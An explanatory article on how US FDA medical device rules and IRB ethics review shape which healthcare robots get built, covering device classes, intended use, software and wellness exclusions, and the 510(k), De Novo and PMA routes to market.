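# How US medical device approval and research ethics review shape which healthcare robots get built

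## What the FDA and ethics boards each control

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device in the United States. An institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee often based at a university or hospital, decides whether researchers may carry out a particular study on people. A company that builds a surgical robot, a powered leg brace or a machine that sedates patients often needs permission from an IRB before it tries the machine on anyone and from the FDA before it sells one. Critics say these reviews slow healthcare robotics and push developers toward modest designs. Defenders reply that if a machine can cut, lift or drug a patient, its maker should first have to show that it is safe.

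### The product and the study

The FDA judges the product. According to *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, an FDA page on surgical robots, the agency seeks "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective for its intended uses. Reviewers look at the design, test results, labeling and, sometimes, patient data.

An IRB judges whether a study's risks to participants are reasonable given what the researchers might learn, and whether the people who enroll will understand what they are agreeing to. It has no say over sales. Even if the FDA has given permission to sell a robot, a researcher must still go to an IRB before enrolling patients in a study of it. The two sets of rules also have different legal origins. Terry, in *Of Regulating Healthcare AI and Robots*, traces the safety rules of American healthcare to state laws on medical practice and federal laws on drugs and devices,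 and places the rules on human research in a "patchwork" of later additions.

A new robot may need both reviews because the FDA may want results from patients before it authorizes the robot, and the maker can get those results only by using the unauthorized robot on patients in a study. An IRB has to approve the study, and for riskier devices the FDA must also grant an investigational device exemption (IDE), which is permission to use an unauthorized device on people for research. The developer of a riskier robot may therefore need the FDA's permission twice, once to run the study and once to sell the product.

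Many projects don't need both reviews. If a robot closely resembles an existing one, its maker may get it to market on laboratory tests alone, with no human study for an IRB to review. A university lab that tests a rehabilitation arm on volunteers but never sells it needs IRB review but not marketing authorization. A robotic cart that carries linen around a hospital needs neither.

Neither body controls what doctors do with a machine once they have it. The FDA says that it generally does not regulate the practice of medicine. It has cleared surgical robots for hysterectomy, prostatectomy and colectomy, all common operations in people with cancer, based on 30 days of patient follow-up. It has not authorized any surgical robot specifically to prevent or treat cancer, but it knows that surgeons use them for that, and they are allowed to. However, anyone who wants to run a clinical study of whether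 the robot works as a cancer treatment, measured by survival or recurrence, needs an investigational device exemption (IDE).

### Intended use and the three device classes

The same robot doing the same operation can be authorized for one purpose and not for another because of its intended use, which is what the maker says or shows the product is for. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How FDA Regulates Artificial Intelligence in Medical Products*, the FDA considers software a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The same logic covers hardware. A motorized leg brace is a medical device if the company sells it to help people walk after a stroke, but it is work equipment if the company sells it to warehouse workers for lifting boxes.

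The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers in every class have general duties, such as registering with the agency, reporting injuries and following quality rules in manufacturing. The classes differ mainly in how much a maker must show the FDA before selling a device.

Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, most of which need no review before sale. It includes battery-powered prosthetic hands, which are among the simplest devices that could be called medical robots.

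Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including the da Vinci surgical robot, whose arms copy the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. Makers usually seek 510(k) clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can take the De Novo route instead.

Class III covers devices that support or sustain life or otherwise carry the highest risk. These need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to show directly that the device is safe and effective. Few robots are in this class. The nearest example is probably Sedasys, a machine without arms or wheels. It gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and reduced the dose when its sensors detected a problem. The FDA approved it in 2013.

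A device's FDA class depends partly on what its maker claims about it, so a company can sometimes face lighter requirements by claiming less. Much of the debate over whether review shapes robot design starts from this fact.

### Robots, AI-enabled devices and "Super Intelligence"

"Robot" and "AI" overlap less in medicine than one might expect. The FDA describes the typical surgical robot as "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control, and Terry objects to the label for the same reason. The agency calls these machines robotically assisted surgical devices (RASDs), and many of them could work without machine learning.

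An AI-enabled medical device uses machine learning or another kind of AI model to perform part of its function, and most have no moving parts. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm, reports that about 1,450 have been authorized, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. A typical device analyzes a scan, so the total is a poor guide to how robots are faring. People who cite it as proof that the FDA is no obstacle to medical AI are mostly talking about image analysis. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no authorized device that used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and in August the FDA was still asking the public how it should review such devices.

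Recent FDA documents also use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI. On September 29, 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to switch terms, and the FDA has used the new one in newly issued documents since November 16 (FDA, 2026). Older guidance remains in effect as written, statutes still use "artificial intelligence", and the change creates no new requirements for device makers.

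### From the 1976 law to the first AI devices

Federal safety law reached drugs in 1938, and device regulation took roughly its present form with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. In 1992 surgeons in California first used the surgical robot Robodoc on a patient. It milled a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant, following a path the surgeon had planned. AESOP, an arm that only held and moved the camera, had FDA clearance by the mid-1990s, but Robodoc was not cleared until 2008. Robodoc cut bone and AESOP did not, so the gap could reflect the difference in risk as much as a preference among regulators for machines that do less on their own. The da Vinci was cleared for general keyhole surgery in 2000. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices begins in 1995, and in 2018 the agency authorized IDx-DR, which uses images of the eye to decide whether a person with diabetes should see a specialist.

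The Congressional Research Service notes that reviewers working under the 1976 framework evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to remain largely unchanged in use, whereas makers of AI-enabled devices expect to keep changing theirs. Stanford Medicine (2025) likewise contrasts AI-enabled devices with pills and implants. KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026), an interview with Brian Miller, a hospital doctor and former FDA official, covers the same mismatch. The mismatch matters most for software that learns, which many robots on the market don't have.

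### Delay and steering

Complaints about medical regulation tend to conflate two claims. The first is that review delays products, so that patients wait, for example, two extra years for a robot that already exists and would help them. The second is that review changes which products companies attempt. A company might leave the surgeon in full control, drop a function, or build billing software instead of a robot because it expects fewer regulatory obstacles.

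Delay and steering need different evidence. A researcher can measure delay from the dates on which companies applied and the FDA decided. Steering leaves fewer records, since the FDA has no file on a robot that nobody built. Researchers have to infer it from what developers say, where investors put their money, or what happens after the FDA changes the rules for one kind of device and not another. The two effects also don't always occur together. A review that is quick only for products resembling old ones still steers developers toward those products, while a slow review that burdened every design equally might delay them all without favoring any.

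Surgical robots show how hard it is to tell whether the rules influence which robots get built. Surgeons directly control nearly all of them. That could be because the rules discourage autonomy, because engineers do not yet know how to build a robot that operates safely by itself, or because hospitals do not want one.

### The Stanford panels of 2016 and 2021

Both sides of the argument appear in the reports of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that publishes an expert panel's assessment of the field every five years.

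In *Healthcare (Annotated)*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues on the 2016 AI100 panel wrote that "outdated regulations and incentive structures" had slowed both research and deployment. In *Healthcare Analytics*, another part of the same report, the panel thought the FDA had been slow to approve innovative software, partly because the agency lacked a clear view of the costs and benefits. The panel also suggested that regulators might be able to approve new treatments faster if they came to see good reporting of problems after sale as a reliable safeguard against some of the risks.

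This evidence is thin. The panel gave no figures for the delay, and its specific complaint about the FDA concerned software, especially diagnostic software, not robots. Stone and colleagues also blamed poor interfaces and the difficulty of putting new technology into such a large and complex system. On medical imaging, the panel noted that most hospital archives had gone digital only in the previous decade, that privacy and other healthcare rules kept data from moving between institutions, and that buyers had little reason to pay because a radiologist would probably still have to look at every picture. Regulation was one of several causes, and nobody had weighed them against each other.

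Five years later, a new panel came close to asking for the reverse in AI100's *WQ2. What are the most pressing challenges and significant opportunities*, a chapter on physical and emotional care. The panel saw an "urgent need to slow down" and to subject care technologies to regulators and pre-market approval. It considered the shortage of care workers largely an economic, political and cultural problem, made worse by low pay and low status, and worried that robots would give families and governments an excuse to stop trying. It understood the temptation to automate, citing projections that the number of people aged 80 or over will rise from 143 million in 2019 to 426 million in 2050 and that the European Union will be short 4 million care workers by 2030. It also objected that companion robots offer only an illusion of care and can be used for surveillance. For example, ElliQ, a tabletop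 companion for older people, lets relatives check a camera and activity sensors in the person's home. The panel also noted that medical facilities had adopted electronic records with little input from doctors and nurses.

The FDA reviews whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use, and that review is not designed to catch most of these harms. The agency has no obvious way to penalize a robot for insincere affection or for letting a son watch his mother through a camera. An IRB comes closer because it reviews consent and privacy, but its authority ends with the study. The 2021 panel was in effect asking for a broader kind of approval than the United States has.

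The two panels contradict each other less than they seem to, because one was mainly considering software that reads scans and the other machines that look after people. Both assume that review before sale affects what companies do. The 2016 panel saw that effect as a drawback, while the 2021 panel saw it as the purpose of review and wanted approval that could "intervene in the technical designs". The third panel reported in 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists twelve takeaways from that report, none of which is about device approval.

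A 2025 report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* recommended expanded FDA oversight and better tools for measuring whether AI works in clinics, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025). One reason it gives, which Stanford Medicine quotes, is that FDA clearance does not necessarily require a maker to show that patients benefit. In the report, former FDA commissioner Robert Califf also warns that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. If he is right, the 2016 panel's trade of quicker approval for better monitoring is weak on monitoring.

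On the other side, *AI's rocky road in health care* (Owens, 2026) describes a report in which the Peterson Health Technology Institute worries that patients will miss out on AI's benefits and puts much of the blame on payment. The AI tools that have spread fastest suit a system in which insurers pay for each service, and they are mostly administrative tools for billing and claims. Payment is a serious alternative to the claim that regulatory review steers what gets built, but the two explanations are hard to test against each other. Congress has excluded administrative software from the definition of a medical device, so billing tools face no FDA review and also fit the way hospitals earn money. Either explanation would predict their success.

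The best argument for stricter review of robots in particular is that they can physically harm patients. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a machine acting on a patient's body can cause immediate and lasting harm, so good performance alone should not justify giving it more freedom to act. How much it may do should also depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat the damage, and contain the consequences. In their example, a system that repositions patients would be restricted, redesigned or refused authorization if it failed these criteria. Review would then deliberately influence which robots get built. Liu and Liu present this as a conceptual framework and say it still needs empirical validation.

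## Deciding whether a robot counts as a medical device

Suppose a company has built a robot arm on a wheeled base, with a gripper, several cameras and a speaker. It could sell the machine to carry linen around a hospital, deliver medicines to the wards, keep an older person company, lift patients out of bed or draw blood. The hardware might be nearly identical for each use, apart from the attachment on the end of the arm. The company could sell the linen carrier without telling the FDA, but it would almost certainly need the agency's permission to sell the version that draws blood.

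### The definition in the statute

The legal definition of a device, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, lists machines among the objects that can qualify, so whether a robot counts depends on its purpose. The definition covers machines meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and any machine that its maker intends to "affect the structure or any function of the body". It excludes products that work mainly through chemical action in the body, most of which are drugs.

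Whether a robot is a medical device depends on its purpose, not on whether it is autonomous or touches anyone. A robot that draws blood for laboratory tests is a device because the tests are for diagnosis. A robot that lifts people who cannot stand is a device because it helps them with a medical condition. A robot that carries linen is not a device because it has no medical purpose of its own. On the usual reading, the same is true of a robot that only moves sealed medicines from the pharmacy to a ward.

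Read literally, the phrase about bodily functions would cover a treadmill, and perhaps a companion robot that cheers people up. Congress has narrowed the definition by excluding some software, and the FDA has promised not to regulate some low-risk products. The definition also covers accessories, so a needle holder sold separately for the arm could itself be a device.

### How the FDA works out what a product is for

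Under the FDA regulation in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a product's intended use is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and spoken statements, but also from the product's design and how the company distributes it, so a company can't settle the question by printing "not a medical device" on the box. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA added the reference to design in 2021. It also lists less obvious evidence, such as a company's directions to its sales force and internal documents that the public never saw.

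If a company calls its robot arm a "household helper" in the brochure but ships it with a padded sling, states a maximum patient weight and sells it mostly to nursing homes, the FDA could reasonably conclude that the arm is a patient lift. Still, the company's own words probably count most. The National Law Review, commenting on an older version of the regulation, observed that courts had nearly always decided intended use from a manufacturer's promotional claims.

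If a maker knows that buyers use its robot for a purpose it never advertised, the FDA may also treat that knowledge as evidence of intent. The regulation protects makers of authorized or exempt devices when the only evidence of intent is their knowledge that healthcare providers use the device in an unapproved way. The linen carrier is not a medical device, so its maker arguably lacks that protection if it learns that nurses are using the arm to pull patients upright.

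A company that resells a product for a different use than the original maker intended must supply labeling for the new use. A manufacturer of general-purpose robot arms can therefore keep selling to factories while a smaller company fits one with a needle and takes on the medical device obligations.

### The software that Congress excluded

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed five categories of software from the definition of a device. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* (2021) lists them:

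- administrative software for healthcare facilities
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease
- electronic medical records
- certain software that stores, transfers or displays data from devices
- certain clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide what to do

These exclusions cover only software functions, so they can exempt some of the programs that come with a moving arm but not the arm itself. *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (Shapiro and Newberger, 2017) describes an administrative category that includes billing, appointment schedules and business analytics. A program that schedules the arm's linen rounds seems to belong there. Even back-office software isn't always excluded. According to the FDA's *Step 2*, a page for developers working out whether their software is a device, a laboratory's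 record-keeping system is generally excluded, but a function that analyzes data from a medical device and flags a result can still be a device.

The exclusion for decision support software matters most for AI. The FDA issued new guidance on it on January 6, 2026, then replaced that version on January 29. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current text by the consultancy Innolitics, lists four conditions that software must meet to be excluded. It must not acquire, process or analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record or a clinical guideline. Its recommendations must go to a healthcare professional. That professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

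A robotic arm that inserts needles would fail almost every criterion for excluding decision support software from the definition of a medical device. If its cameras look for a vein, the software is analyzing a medical image, even if the company originally installed the cameras for steering. If it tracks a patient's glucose continuously, it is processing a pattern, whereas a single laboratory result would count as medical information. If it advises the patient or a relative about treatment, it fails because neither is a healthcare professional. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. If the arm inserts the needle itself, it also fails, because it is acting rather than making a recommendation.

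The January revision did relax the policy on software that offers a doctor a single recommendation. Such software is still technically a device, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Critics of the 2022 guidance had wanted something like this. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes their complaint that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute and so inhibited new products. The change does not cover urgent decisions. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from a few routine facts can qualify, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot, because the FDA worries that people in a hurry will do whatever the computer suggests.

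Most useful robots act on live sensor data within seconds. The exclusion therefore does very little for a company whose machine carries out medical advice, though it helps one that sells advice to doctors.

### The wellness policy

Hardware can avoid device requirements by a separate, less secure route. In *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on January 6, the FDA says it does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, or to enforce device requirements if they are. To qualify, a product must present a low risk to users and other people, and its maker must intend it only for general wellness.

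The first test depends mostly on how the maker words its claims. A maker may claim that a product promotes relaxation, sleep, fitness or mental acuity. It may mention a chronic disease only by claiming that the product encourages healthy choices that "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and only where experts generally accept the link. So the maker of a companion robot can claim that it helps its owner manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. The FDA accepts claims about helping people with impaired mobility take part in recreation, such as those for beach wheelchairs, but not a claim that an artificial leg enables amputees to walk.

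A product fails the second test if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA also recommends that makers check whether it already actively regulates products of the same type. In one of the FDA's examples, a product that advises athletes based on the lactic acid in their blood makes a wellness claim, but is not low risk if it takes the blood from a vein. The blood-drawing arm fails for the same reason, however its maker describes it.

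Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) points out that Congress excluded wellness software from the definition of a medical device, whereas other wellness products depend on the FDA's enforcement policy. A relaxation app is therefore outside the definition by law, but a robot that offers the same relaxation with its arm may be a device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate. The agency could change that policy without Congress, and possibly without consulting the public. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued both of the January 6 documents without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. An investor deciding whether to fund several years of hardware development might reasonably prefer a statutory exclusion to an enforcement policy.

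### The five jobs compared

With those rules in hand, the likely answers for the arm are as follows.

| Job | Is it a device? | Likely class | Sales claims that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry linen | No | None | "Prevents hospital infections" |
| Deliver medicines | No, if it only moves sealed packages | None | "Releases each dose when the patient is due to take it" |
| Keep an older person company | Usually not, or the FDA leaves it alone | None | "Treats depression" or "reduces agitation in dementia" |
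| Lift a patient | Yes | Class I or II | "Lifts boxes", provided the design and customers fit the claim |
| Draw blood | Yes | Probably Class II | None, as long as it has a needle |

Some of these boundaries are odd. The FDA treats hospital carts that hold resuscitation supplies as Class I devices, even though the carts only store and move the supplies. If a company advertised its linen carrier as an emergency cart, the carrier would probably count as a device. Whether a machine that delivers medicine counts as a device depends on which part of the route from pharmacy to patient it handles. Systems that store a patient's prescriptions at home, release them on a schedule set by a clinician and keep a record are Class II devices.

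The FDA puts patient lifts that run on mains electricity in Class II and battery-powered ones in Class I, and normally requires no 510(k) clearance for either. A battery-powered arm that lifts a frail person out of bed could therefore, in principle, reach the market without any FDA review of its performance, although its maker would still have the general duties that apply to every class. However, a maker can lose the exemption if its product works in a fundamentally different way from existing ones. A motorized hoist controlled by a nurse keeps the exemption, but an arm that plans its own grip on the patient might lose it and need clearance. The rules here fairly clearly favor the simpler, human-controlled machine, which is defensible because an arm that misjudges its grip could drop someone.

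For drawing blood, the company would probably look for a predicate or, failing that, use the De Novo route.

### Companion, massage and disinfection robots

Real products mostly fit this reasoning. PARO is a robotic baby seal from Japan that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it, and care homes use it with residents who have dementia. In the United States, it has been a Class II biofeedback device since 2009. ElliQ, a tabletop companion, talks to older people, suggests activities and gives reminders. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, sells it without FDA authorization.

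PARO and ElliQ differ in regulatory status because of how they are promoted rather than what their hardware can do. PARO's promoters present it as therapy for patients, while Intuition Robotics presents ElliQ as a companion, even though ElliQ asks people how they are and PARO can't hold a conversation. Loneliness is not on the FDA's list of wellness purposes, but a product that claims only to relieve it may not be a device in the first place. If ElliQ began to recommend treatments for its owner's symptoms, that function would count as a device under the decision-support guidance.

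PARO's Class II status also does not show that the FDA has examined trials in people with dementia. Some prescription biofeedback devices for relaxation are in Class II and do not need 510(k) clearance.

Massage robots face little review, even though they touch people for an hour at a time. The FDA puts powered massagers with a medical purpose, such as relieving minor muscle aches, in Class I and normally requires no clearance for them. A maker that promises only relaxation can try to rely on the wellness policy instead. The American company Aescape puts robotic massage tables in hotels and gyms, and a product like that probably needs no clearance on either basis. A claim to treat sciatica or speed recovery from surgery would be harder to fit under either the massager category or the wellness policy.

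The FDA regulates some robots that never touch patients, including ones that disinfect hospital rooms with ultraviolet light after everyone has left. In 2023 it granted De Novo authorization to LightStrike+, made by the Texas company Xenex, as a Class II device for reducing microbes on surfaces. The robot's purpose is medical because hospitals buy it to help stop infections from spreading. A robot marketed only for mopping the same floor needs nothing from the FDA. By then Xenex had been selling earlier models of its disinfection robot to hospitals for about a decade, so the boundary was evidently too unclear, or too loosely enforced, to keep such robots off the market.

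### How health claims turn a product into a device

A company usually comes to sell a medical device gradually, as its marketing claims change. It might first describe the companion version of the arm as "good company". The next brochure might add that the robot helps people relax, which the wellness policy allows. The company might then add sleep tracking and say it "may help living well with anxiety", which the policy can still allow. If the marketing says a year later that the robot detects the early signs of depression and alerts the family doctor, the robot becomes a device, even if its motors haven't changed.

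The clearest recent case involves WHOOP, a Boston company whose fitness wristband has a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure daily. The FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2025) records that agency staff met the company twice in May 2025 and received a written explanation of the feature in June. On July 14, the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter, its formal notice that it believes a company is breaking the law. It did so because it had not authorized the feature for any use.

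WHOOP said that its blood pressure feature was about wellness. The FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature Marketing* (2025). The National Law Review reports that the FDA's warning letter also cited the company's promise of "medical grade" insights. According to Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far*, the agency was also concerned that a user might blame her poor sleep on high blood pressure and take additional medication. Under that reasoning, deleting "medical grade" from the website would not have been enough to satisfy the FDA.

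WHOOP kept the feature running, and the FDA then changed its policy. The agency's January 2026 wellness guidance lists a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure as an example of an acceptable product, so long as the maker has validated the blood pressure values and implies no medical use. The FDA closed the case on June 17, saying that it did not intend to enforce device requirements on the modified feature (*WHOOP, Inc*, 2026). PhoneArena reports that WHOOP had agreed to drop the labels that marked a reading as normal or elevated. The company describes its changes as "purely visual" (Fierce Biotech, *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*).

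The closeout letter cites changes to both the product and the policy, so nobody can tell whether deleting two labels would have satisfied the FDA under the old guidance. The case does show that a product can move from illegal to tolerated in under a year while its measurement stays essentially the same.

Robot makers can expect less from the new policy than wearable makers. According to JD Supra's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary told Fox Business that companies could avoid regulation if their product was "simply providing information". That description fits a wristband much better than a robotic arm. None of the nine worked examples in the wellness guidance is a robot, and the main addition concerns sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure without breaking the skin. The 2026 changes probably widened the regulatory gap between products that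 give people information about their bodies and machines that physically act on them.

### What the boundary rewards

A company benefits financially when its robot falls outside the definition. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), another law firm's note, says that going straight to market can significantly affect a product's strategy, costs and launch date. A company with one robotic arm and limited funds can sell the linen carrier this year and use the revenue to improve it. To sell the blood-drawing version, it would probably have to pay for tests, and perhaps a study on patients, before earning anything. Other things being equal, the rules give the company a financial reason to choose the linen carrier.

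Hospital delivery companies might have chosen to carry linen rather than draw blood even without the FDA, because finding a vein in a patient who may flinch is a much harder engineering problem than finding an elevator. Device status also matters less for lifts and massagers, whose makers may have device obligations but no review before sale. Costs rise more when a company needs clearance or a De Novo grant.

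The rule meant to stop companies from making health claims they can't support also weakens their incentive to pay for the evidence that would support them. Suppose the maker of a companion robot runs a good trial and finds that the robot relieves depression. Advertising the result would make the robot a medical device, but the maker can keep selling the same robot as pleasant company if it doesn't mention the finding.

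The main objection to the boundary is that products on the unregulated side can hurt people. In the WHOOP letter, quoted in The National Law Review, the FDA warned that a wrong blood pressure reading could have consequences including stroke, heart attack and premature death. The new policy relies on makers to validate their own numbers, and the FDA states that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. Robots can cause harm more directly. A heavy linen carrier that fails to detect a patient on crutches in a corridor can break the patient's hip, and a delivery robot can bring the wrong medicine.

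Products that the FDA doesn't regulate are still subject to other laws. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers many household products, although it does not generally approve them before sale, and injured people can sue. A hospital can also require its own tests before it allows a robot in its corridors. A full medical review would be hard to justify for every machine that might bump into someone, since warehouses and airports use such machines without one.

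The stronger part of the objection is that the FDA's injury reports would be a poor way to find out if companion robots were regularly tripping their owners. The maker of a linen carrier has no duty to report injuries to the FDA, and under its wellness policy the agency does not intend to enforce the reporting duty for low-risk wellness products.

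## Choosing a route to market

Now that the company knows its blood-drawing arm is a medical device, it has to decide how to ask the FDA for permission to sell the arm. The choice affects the fee, the wait and, above all, what the company will have to prove, but the law limits the options. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency's main guidance on the subject, the law automatically puts a new device in Class III unless it is substantially equivalent to a predicate. A maker without a predicate has to get a De Novo request granted or go through premarket approval.

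The starting presumption is therefore about novelty rather than danger. The law treats an unfamiliar device as high-risk until its maker shows otherwise.

### The three routes side by side

The fees in the table are for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, and come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The goals and times come from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). The times are averages for applications the FDA received in fiscal year 2024, nearly all of which it has now decided. "FDA days" are the days an application is under review, excluding any time it is on hold while the company answers a request for more information.

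| | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Makers of devices with a predicate, mostly Class II | Makers of new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate | Makers of Class III devices |
| What the FDA asks | Is it as safe and effective as the predicate, for the same use? | Would the rules for Class I or II be enough to keep this kind of device safe and effective? | Has the maker shown directly that this device is safe and effective? |
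| Usual evidence | Comparison with the predicate and laboratory tests, sometimes animal or patient data | Laboratory tests, often with animal and patient data | Clinical studies, plus laboratory tests and manufacturing details |
| Standard fee | $28,653 | $191,020 | $636,732 |
| Small-business fee | $7,163 | $47,755 | $159,183 |
| FDA's goal for 2027 | 95% within 90 FDA days | 90% within 150 FDA days | 90% within 180 FDA days, or 320 with an advisory panel |
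| Average FDA days | 75 | 121 | 171 |
| Average total days | 144 | 248 | 320 |

The PMA averages include some major changes to already approved devices, but exclude the few applications that the FDA sent to a panel of outside experts. So far, the FDA has decided six of these panel applications from fiscal years 2023 and 2024, in about 440 days on average.

The FDA decided 99% of the 2024 510(k)s within its target of 90 FDA days, which exclude the time companies spend answering its questions. Total time averaged 144 days, nearly half of it spent on those answers. Whether that half counts as regulatory delay depends on whether the questions were necessary, which can't be determined from the dates. The FDA and industry also share goals for total time, now 112 days for a 510(k) and 285 for a PMA according to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, and the simple averages exceed both goals. Waits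 may be getting longer. MedTech Dive (2026) reports an analysis by the investment bank BTIG, which found that 510(k) clearances in the first half of 2026 took about 156 days. PMAs took about 599, but there were only 23 of them and a few outliers raised the average.

A De Novo takes about three and a half months longer than a 510(k). Most hardware companies could survive that delay, but the lower odds of success are a more serious problem. The FDA cleared 83% of the 510(k)s it accepted for review in fiscal year 2024, but granted only 40% of the De Novo requests. It declined a quarter of the De Novo requests, and the rest ended when the company withdrew or stopped responding.

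Those odds don't prove that the FDA is hard on new ideas. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, a summary of its draft agreement with industry, reports that 81% of De Novo applicants in fiscal year 2025 qualified as small businesses, against 51% of 510(k) applicants, and small companies may send weaker applications. Results also vary a lot between FDA offices. Among requests from fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the office for surgical devices granted 14 of 27, while the office for neurological and physical medicine devices, which covers exoskeletons, granted 6 of 21. The second figure is a weak guide for an exoskeleton maker, because both offices review many products besides robots and the neurological office has since granted 9 of the 13 requests it has decided from 2025.

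### The Makower survey

The fee is a small part of what it costs to bring a device to market. The best-known estimate of the rest, now sixteen years old, comes from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), a survey of about 200 device companies by Makower, Meer and Denend. The companies reported spending an average of about $31 million to take a 510(k) product from concept to clearance, including about $24 million on activities that depended on or related to the FDA. For a PMA product, the figures were about $94 million and $75 million.

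People still quote these numbers, usually without explaining where they came from. Trade associations for device makers and venture capitalists backed the survey, and Makower was a device entrepreneur and investor. The respondents were a self-selected minority of the industry, and companies with a grievance had more reason to reply. Nobody audited the costs. The "FDA-related" share also includes testing that a careful company would have done anyway, so it overstates what a developer would save without the FDA. The survey is a useful record of what companies told policymakers in 2010, but a poor guide to the cost of a robot in 2026, partly because De Novo requests are now much faster.

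### How the substantial equivalence test works

Suppose a company builds a surgical robot much like the da Vinci, except that it can also sew up a cut in the bowel by itself while the surgeon watches. The company wants to use the 510(k) route with a da Vinci as its predicate. The FDA's reviewers would work through a series of questions, which the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit, sets out in its *510k Decision Making Flowchart*.

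1. *Is the predicate legally on the market?* Yes. (A device that needed a PMA would not count.)
2. *Do the two devices have the same intended use?* Arguably. According to the FDA, treating a different disease or group of patients doesn't automatically create a new intended use. It does so if the difference might affect safety or effectiveness in a way that a comparison with the predicate can't settle. Surgeons use both robots to sew tissue in keyhole surgery, so the company has a case.
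3. *Do they have the same technological characteristics?* No. The statute counts any significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features, and software that places stitches is surely one.
4. *Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?* Yes, and the 510(k) fails here. With a da Vinci, reviewers need to know whether the instrument follows the surgeon's hand. With the new robot, they also need to know whether the software recognizes the right tissue, what it does if the bowel moves or bleeds, and whether the surgeon can take over in time. Those questions don't arise for the predicate, because a surgeon makes the decisions.
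5. *Are the test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective?* The reviewers never get this far.

The order of the questions matters a great deal because the FDA can reject a 510(k) at question 4, before it considers performance data at question 5. The company might have excellent data showing that its robot's stitches leak less often than a surgeon's, but when the FDA rejects a 510(k) at question 4, it typically doesn't discuss performance in its letter. The FDA can therefore reject a robot that is better than its predicate and clear one that is no better than a machine from 2000.

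The company can't get around the problem by citing a da Vinci as the predicate for its robot's purpose and Robodoc, which mills bone along a planned path, as the predicate for its autonomy. The FDA calls this a "split predicate" and does not accept it. Automation doesn't always fail question 4, though. A function that filters out tremor in a surgeon's hand probably passes, because reviewers still mainly need to know whether the instrument goes where the surgeon intends.

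A 510(k) is cheap because the FDA relies partly on its earlier finding that the predicate is safe and effective, so the maker only has to account for the differences. Question 4 is sensible because that finding is very little evidence of how well software will make a decision that a surgeon used to make.

### Why predicates reward small steps

Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, concluded that 510(k) clearance is "more feasible if small steps toward automation are taken". Their example is the CyberKnife, a robotic arm that aims beams of radiation at tumors from many angles and adjusts as the patient breathes. It was the first system to offer this kind of treatment anywhere in the body without bolting the patient to a frame. Its maker, Accuray, still began by showing that it was substantially equivalent to the Clinac 600SR, an existing Varian radiotherapy machine. Accuray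 then used earlier versions of the CyberKnife as predicates for later ones as it added features such as respiratory tracking.

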